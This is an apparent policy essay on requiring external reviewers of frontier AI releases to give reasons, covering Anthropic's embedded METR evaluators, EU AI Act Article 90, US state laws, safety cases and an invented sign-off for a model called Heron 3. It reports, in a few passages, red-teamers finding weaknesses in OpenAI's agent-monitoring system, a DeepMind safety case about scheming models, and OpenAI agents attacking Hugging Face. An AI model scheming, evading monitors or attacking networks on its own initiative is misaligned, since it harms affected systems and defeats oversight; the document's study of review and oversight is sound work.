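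Six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic, with roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic does not let them see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of its models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. It encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues who work on similar risks. METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the embedded team's work.

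Anthropic has given up the veto it held over METR's earlier review. It can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights under the company's three-tier system.

| Tier | Access | May the evaluator publish? |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
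| Second | More information | Yes, subject to redactions it can contest publicly |
| Third (METR) | Close to an employee's | Much as in the second tier |

These terms give METR a right to publish its reasons, but none of the reported terms requires it to do so or sets a deadline for its report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says that METR will publish its own assessments, and METR's past reviews suggest that these will contain full explanations. But a less forthcoming successor could apparently spend a year inside the company and report one line, and the public would have no way to demand a fuller explanation.

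SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, has even less freedom, because Anthropic can stop it publishing what it finds. Anthropic has more reason to check a text on weapons than one on employee surveys, but a power to remove dangerous details would meet the security concern without letting it block the whole review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

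Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. Another is that bank examiners normally report in confidence to the bank and to a government agency that can order changes. METR cannot order changes, so its influence depends almost entirely on what it can tell other people.

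OpenAI has also let outsiders examine its safeguards. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. Testing a safeguard is a narrower task than the one Altman had promised to open to outsiders.

### The European scientific panel

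The EU's AI Act expressly requires a group of outside experts to give reasons. The Act created this scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter rules on "systemic risk".

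The alert must be "duly reasoned". It must name a contact at the company that provides the model, describe the relevant facts, give the panel's reasons, and include any other information the panel considers relevant. An alert saying only that most of the experts were worried would not comply.

The AI Office may then demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the company to reduce the risk, but it must first inform a board of representatives from the member states. It does not have to do any of this, and Article 90 does not require it to explain to the panel why it has not acted. The article also does not provide for publishing the alert. The panel gives its reasons to help an official decide, much as the reactor committee did for the Atomic Energy Commission.

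A company that objected to a later measure might challenge the alert that led to it, as the makers of the slimming pills challenged the medicines committee's opinion. That challenge would be harder to win, because the Commission had to consult the medicines committee, whereas the AI Office can investigate a model without waiting for an alert. A badly reasoned alert therefore need not undermine the measure.

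Article 90 requires the panel to give reasons only when it issues an alert. If its members discuss a new model and decide that it is not dangerous enough for an alert, they do not have to record why. An alert can lead to an intrusive investigation, so the company has a strong claim to reasons for it. But if a model that the panel had considered later did serious harm, nobody could use Article 90 to find out why the panel had not issued an alert.

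### The European code of practice

The Commission's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, deals with outside evaluators more directly. Its safety chapter generally expects signatories to have independent evaluators test their most powerful models. Exceptions apply if, for instance, a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The developer sends the AI Office a report on the model, with any available reports by the evaluators. If it used no independent evaluators, it has to justify their absence.

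The code requires a developer that does not use an outside evaluator to explain why, but it does not require an evaluator to say whether the model is safe enough to release. An evaluator could meet the requirements with a table of test scores and a description of the method. The AI Office receives the developer's own argument for accepting the risk, and the public may get only a summary.

What an evaluator can explain also depends on what it has seen. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. They add that the code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. An evaluator given three days with a model could truthfully report finding no way round the safeguards, but a reader who did not know about the time limit would be too reassured.

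### American statutes and the White House accord

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The law does not require evaluators to explain their conclusions or developers to publish the evaluators' reports. If a developer redacts a document it has to publish, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as its reasons for secrecy allow.

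New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach and also relies on disclosure by the developer. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Because these audits follow the calendar rather than the release schedule, a model released just after one audit could be in use for nearly a year before the next. Even a fully reasoned audit report might then come too late to affect the decision to release the model.

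Two California bills introduced in 2025 took other approaches. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and that certification help developers defend themselves against some lawsuits. That would have made the certificate more valuable to a developer than the reasons for it. AB 1405 was mainly about who may work as an AI auditor, and proposed a public register and rules on independence. Such rules can keep out auditors with a conflict of interest, but they don't ensure that auditors explain their conclusions.

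Six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. UA.News describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so neither the public nor the government could sue to obtain an auditor's reasons. An auditor could issue a one-sentence certificate, or none, without breaking the law.

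| Rule or agreement | Must the reviewer explain its conclusion? | Who receives the explanation? | Would a bare certificate be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, when a formal review takes place | Yes, most fully when it disagrees | Anthropic and the public | No |
| METR's terms as an embedded evaluator | It may, but no reported term requires it | The public, after any redactions | Apparently |
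| EU AI Act, Article 90 | Yes, if the panel issues an alert | The AI Office | No, but silence needs no reasons |
| EU code of practice | It reports on its tests, with no opinion on release required | The AI Office, through the developer | A certificate is not required, but test results are |
| California's SB 53 | No | Nobody; the developer discloses how far evaluators were involved | Yes |
| White House accord | No enforceable duty | Nobody has a legal right to it | Yes |

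Auditors' reports on company accounts have changed in a similar way. For decades, an auditor's published opinion was mostly standard wording, from which investors could learn that the accounts were sound but little about what had been hard to judge. British regulators began to require more in 2013, and American regulators followed for the largest companies in 2019. Auditors now have to describe the most difficult matters they dealt with, such as the value of a doubtful loan, and how they approached them. They still give a short overall opinion, but investors can now see which parts of it rest on difficult judgements.

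## What should a reasoned sign-off on a model release contain?

Duties to give reasons developed mainly for public bodies, whose conclusions affect people who cannot go elsewhere. A developer's safety board is private, and no court reviews its advice. A car maker doesn't have to publish why its engineers approved a new brake, so it isn't obvious why an AI developer should have to publish why its board approved a new model.

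English courts have occasionally been willing to review private bodies. In *Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that courts could review the Takeover Panel, which policed company takeovers in the City of London without legal powers of its own, because it was in effect doing a public job. But in *Aga Khan* (1993), the same court refused to review the Jockey Club, which ran British horse racing, because racehorse owners had agreed to its rules by contract. A safety board is further from public power than either, since it polices only its employer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may create a body more like the Takeover Panel. Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that they plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

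The best argument for extending the duty to private boards is that outsiders bear much of the risk. If criminals use a new model to shut down a hospital's computers, they harm patients who never chose to use the model. A pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes didn't choose the car either, and the law lets him sue afterwards without requiring the engineers to give him their reasons beforehand. But a lawsuit is a poor remedy if nobody can trace the attack to a particular model, or if the damage exceeds what the developer could pay.

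Developers also invite the public to rely on their boards. A company that tells customers its experts have reviewed a model should be able to say what the experts thought. This argument is fair morally but weak legally, because in *Caparo* (1990) the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who bought its shares in reliance on the accounts they had approved.

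Auditing is nevertheless the clearest proof that the law can make private experts explain their conclusions about private companies, but it took legislation and regulators to create that duty. These arguments are reasons for a legislature to create a duty here, since courts are unlikely to do so on their own.

### Who could enforce it?

| Enforcer | What it could do about an unexplained approval | Main weakness |
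|---|---|---|
| A regulator | Hold up the release until the reviewer explains | It needs a statute that gives it this power |
| A company charter | Let directors, and sometimes shareholders or a state attorney general, demand reasons | The company can usually amend it |
| A contract | Let a large customer refuse the model or sue | Only the parties can enforce it |
| An insurer | Refuse cover or charge more for it | It cares only about losses it would have to pay |

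A regulator would be the strongest of these. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that American law require government agencies or licensed outsiders to test the most advanced models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Companies would remain liable for harm even if they had complied. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the government could also block models it judged unsafe. OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal within hours. They want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, but they left open who would enforce this, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.

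Congress has not required reasoned sign-offs on model releases. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American legislation has largely stalled but that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January. Any statute would need to require reasons for clearances as well as refusals, because a developer would sue over a blocked model but nobody has the same incentive to challenge a clearance.

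Florida's attorney general asked a judge for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its guardrails, Zvi reports. If a judge issued such an order, someone would have to decide whether a one-line approval satisfied it.

Under company law, a missing record can already count against directors. In *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. He had obtained the board's minutes, which showed no regular discussion of food safety, and Delaware's Supreme Court let his claim go ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. But the claim was for harm to Blue Bell, not to the people who ate the ice cream, and directors can defeat such a claim by showing that they made a good-faith effort to monitor safety, even if their reasoning was poor.

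Customers and insurers might ask for more. A hospital group could refuse to buy a model without a reasoned sign-off, and an insurer could read the confidential version before setting a premium. Neither has much reason to share what it learns with the public. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million also has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion.

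### What a safety case is

Before a reviewer can sign off a release, the developer has to explain why it thinks the model is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers do this in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has a main claim, smaller claims that together support it, and evidence for the smaller claims.

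Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need to understand its own situation and to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can. It argued from test results that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

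Six outside reviewers examined that argument for about a day a week over three months. In their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers praised DeepMind for stating its argument clearly and releasing its tests. But they could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. The case covered "internal deployment", and they could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

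The reviewers then checked every step for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt it. They found a serious one in the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty software that sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes. Nobody hid anything in either case. Both events were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. But the CrowdStrike example still undermines the claim, because a model acting to cause harm might also need only one bad change that nobody checked properly.

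The reviewers also asked how long the case would remain valid. A model that understands its situation is more useful, so DeepMind is working to develop this ability, even though it is one of those whose absence would make Gemini safe. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to include a description of the behaviour that would invalidate it.

OpenAI has proposed making documents like this compulsory inside the company. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it argued that structured safety documentation should be required before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called these an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

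*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing the safety case for a training run. Someone outside the training team writes a dissent setting out possible flaws in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The board's safety committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every training run that relies on that case.

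The written dissent comes close to the *Artegodan* rule that a committee must answer significant contrary opinions. But the guidelines cover the training of models, not their release, as The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that models now need a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release. It said the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting determinations.

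A safety case, however good, is the developer's argument, and the sign-off is the reviewer's judgement of that argument. The developer wants to release the model, and the people who write the case may sincerely overlook what counts against it. A reviewer can agree with the conclusion but reject the argument, as METR did with Anthropic's survey. It would then misreport its own view if it only countersigned the developer's document.

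### A sign-off for an invented model

Suppose a developer called Calder wants to release a model called Heron 3. It asks a panel of five outside experts to review its safety case. The companies, the model and all the numbers in this example are invented. A bare approval might read:

> The panel has reviewed the safety case for Heron 3 and considers the risks acceptable. Approved by four votes to one.

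Calder's directors could not tell from this whether the panel had approved a release to everyone or only to some customers, what worried the fifth member, or what new information should lead them to withdraw the model. The table gives a reasoned version, with the changes the panel would make before publishing it.

| Part | Full version, for Calder's directors | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May Calder release Heron to 3,000 verified business customers for six months? The panel considered only whether criminals could use it for cyberattacks. | The same |
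| Evidence seen | Calder's safety case, the records of every trial attack, a report by the security firm Northgate, and ten days' use of Heron | Omits the name of the hospital software in the trials |
| Evidence not seen | Any trial longer than two days, or any test of Heron combined with other attack tools | The same |
| Finding on ability (5–0) | Without safeguards, Heron broke into a copy of a hospital network in 12 of 40 attempts. High confidence. | The same |
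| Finding on safeguards (5–0) | With safeguards on, skilled attackers failed in all 300 trials, so their true success rate is probably below 1 per cent. Moderate confidence, because real attackers have more than two days. | The same |
| Finding on attackers (4–1) | About two capable criminal groups will get past Calder's identity checks in six months. Low confidence, because Calder can count only the groups it has caught. | Omits the groups' names and how Calder spotted them |
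| Link to the conclusion | If two groups each make one attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is below about 2 per cent. | The same |
| Judgement about acceptable risk | The panel would accept a chance of up to 5 per cent, because customers will use Heron to find and repair flaws in their own systems. | The same |
| Strongest contrary evidence | Northgate beat an earlier version of the safeguards in 4 of 50 trials by splitting an attack between several accounts. Calder now links such accounts. The attackers in the 300 later trials knew the trick and were free to use it. | Says that Northgate found a weakness and that later trials covered it, but not how it worked |
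| Dissent | One member expects each group to return under new names and make ten attempts in all. That would raise the chance to about 18 per cent, and she would refuse the release. | Names her only if she agrees |
| Conditions | Calder rejects applicants with links to suspended accounts, reports the number of hostile groups every month, and asks for a new sign-off before any wider release. | The same |
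| What would reverse the conclusion | A customer completes an attack, or Calder finds more than five hostile groups among its customers. | The same |

The arithmetic is simple enough for a director to check. If attackers succeeded 1 per cent of the time, the chance that they would fail in all 300 trials would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. A higher success rate would make 300 failures even less likely, so the panel thinks the true rate is probably below 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is about 2 per cent in two attempts and 18 per cent in twenty. With five groups it is just under 5 per cent, so the panel's limit on the number of groups follows from the risk it was willing to accept.

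The calculation also explains why the panel would not approve a release to everyone. If Calder dropped its identity checks and 40 groups gained access, the chance of at least one successful attack could be as high as 33 per cent. A customer who saw only the word "approved" might assume that the panel would accept that risk.

The sign-off is most open to challenge on its estimate of the number of criminal groups. The panel has low confidence in that number, the conclusion depends heavily on it, and the dissenter rejects the assumption that each group will try only once. The panel answers her with the condition about suspended accounts, which is reasonable, but no trial tested it.

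A director needs evidence to reject the findings or the arithmetic, but not to reject the 5 per cent limit, which the panel has labelled a judgement about acceptable risk. The separate votes on the findings also show that the four members who approved the release did so for the same reasons.

The public version leaves out only what would help an attacker or expose a person. Calder might also want to remove the Northgate result because it is embarrassing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, agreed terms with OpenAI in November 2026 that address this problem. According to Apollo's account, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any gaps affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally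 confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. A sign-off that relied on staff interviews would need a similar rule, or the developer could keep out the most revealing evidence by declining to confirm it.

### If the board is in a hurry

If Calder had already announced a launch date and gave the panel two days, the panel could still fill in every part of the form. But an honest panel would have to write that it had used Heron for an afternoon and read a sample of the trial records, and it would have to list more evidence it had not seen. Readers could then give the approval less weight. They could not do this if the panel gave no reasons, because the approval would look the same after two days as after two months.

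The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four months of one person's working time, and OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month after GPT-6 Astra. A developer on that schedule would have to bring in reviewers well before finishing the model, or accept that the reviewers would miss things.

Written warnings don't slow down an organisation if nobody has to answer them. In a New York Times investigation that DT Next published as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, two employees say they e-mailed OpenAI's executives months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. They say the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously. Its new guidelines oblige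 the training team to reply to a dissent. A rule like that would at least have called for an answer about monitoring.

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. Few people have more experience writing this kind of document, yet he does not think the reports were enough, and he doubts that rules are the main problem. He left the company and argued in The Atlantic that it rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care. "We need to talk about culture," he wrote, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it did abandon the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

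### If the developer pays the reviewer

A panel that hopes Calder will hire it again has an incentive to be lenient. Written reasons would expose crude leniency. If the panel had found that attackers succeeded in 30 of the 300 trials and still approved the release, any reader could see that the findings did not support the approval.

They would not expose a reviewer who picked a convenient value for an uncertain number. Calder's records might support any estimate from two hostile groups to eight. An estimate of eight would put the risk at nearly 8 per cent, above the panel's limit, while two would put it well below. A panel could choose two and report low confidence without writing anything false. It could also decide not to run the trial most likely to embarrass its client. The list of evidence not seen would help only readers who knew enough to see why that trial mattered.

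Publishing the fee and letting someone other than the developer choose the reviewer would reduce the incentive. But limiting the developer's involvement can leave reviewers without basic facts, as happened when DeepMind's only part in the review of its safety case was to clarify what the main claim meant and comment on a draft.

### If the conclusion came first

A dishonest panel might decide to approve Heron before reading anything and then write the same document shown in the table. It could work backwards from the risk estimate it needed, and set its limit at 5 per cent because it already knew the estimate was 2 per cent. Nobody could detect this from the text, even by applying the *Wingfoot* standard.

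Dated records would help more than fuller reasons. Before Calder runs the 300 trials, the panel could record its limit of 5 per cent and the results that would make it refuse, so that it cannot adjust the limit to fit the results. Members could also write down their individual views before they meet. Somebody outside the panel would need to hold these records, because a panel willing to invent its reasons could also backdate them.

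An assigned dissenter may also help, provided she feels free to criticise the safety case bluntly. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI answered that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the decision was "not about raising safety concerns". Outsiders cannot judge who is right about the dismissals, but even if OpenAI is entirely right, its employees could still be frightened, and what they write depends on what they think will happen to them. If the dissenter on the Heron panel had kept quiet, the sign-off would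 have recorded a unanimous vote and looked more reassuring than the one in the table.

A sign-off also omits dangers that nobody thought of. Zvi welcomed OpenAI's guidelines as a great improvement but worried that they rely on listing risks, and he doubted that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The Heron panel considered only criminals' use of the model, not whether Heron might attack a network on its own initiative. Because the sign-off states the question the panel considered, a reader who has heard of the attack on Hugging Face will notice the omission, though many readers would probably have missed it before July 2026. DeepMind's reviewers recommend that outsiders work out for themselves how a system could cause harm and then compare their list with the developer's. This gives them a better chance of finding a missing danger than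 reading the developer's argument more closely.
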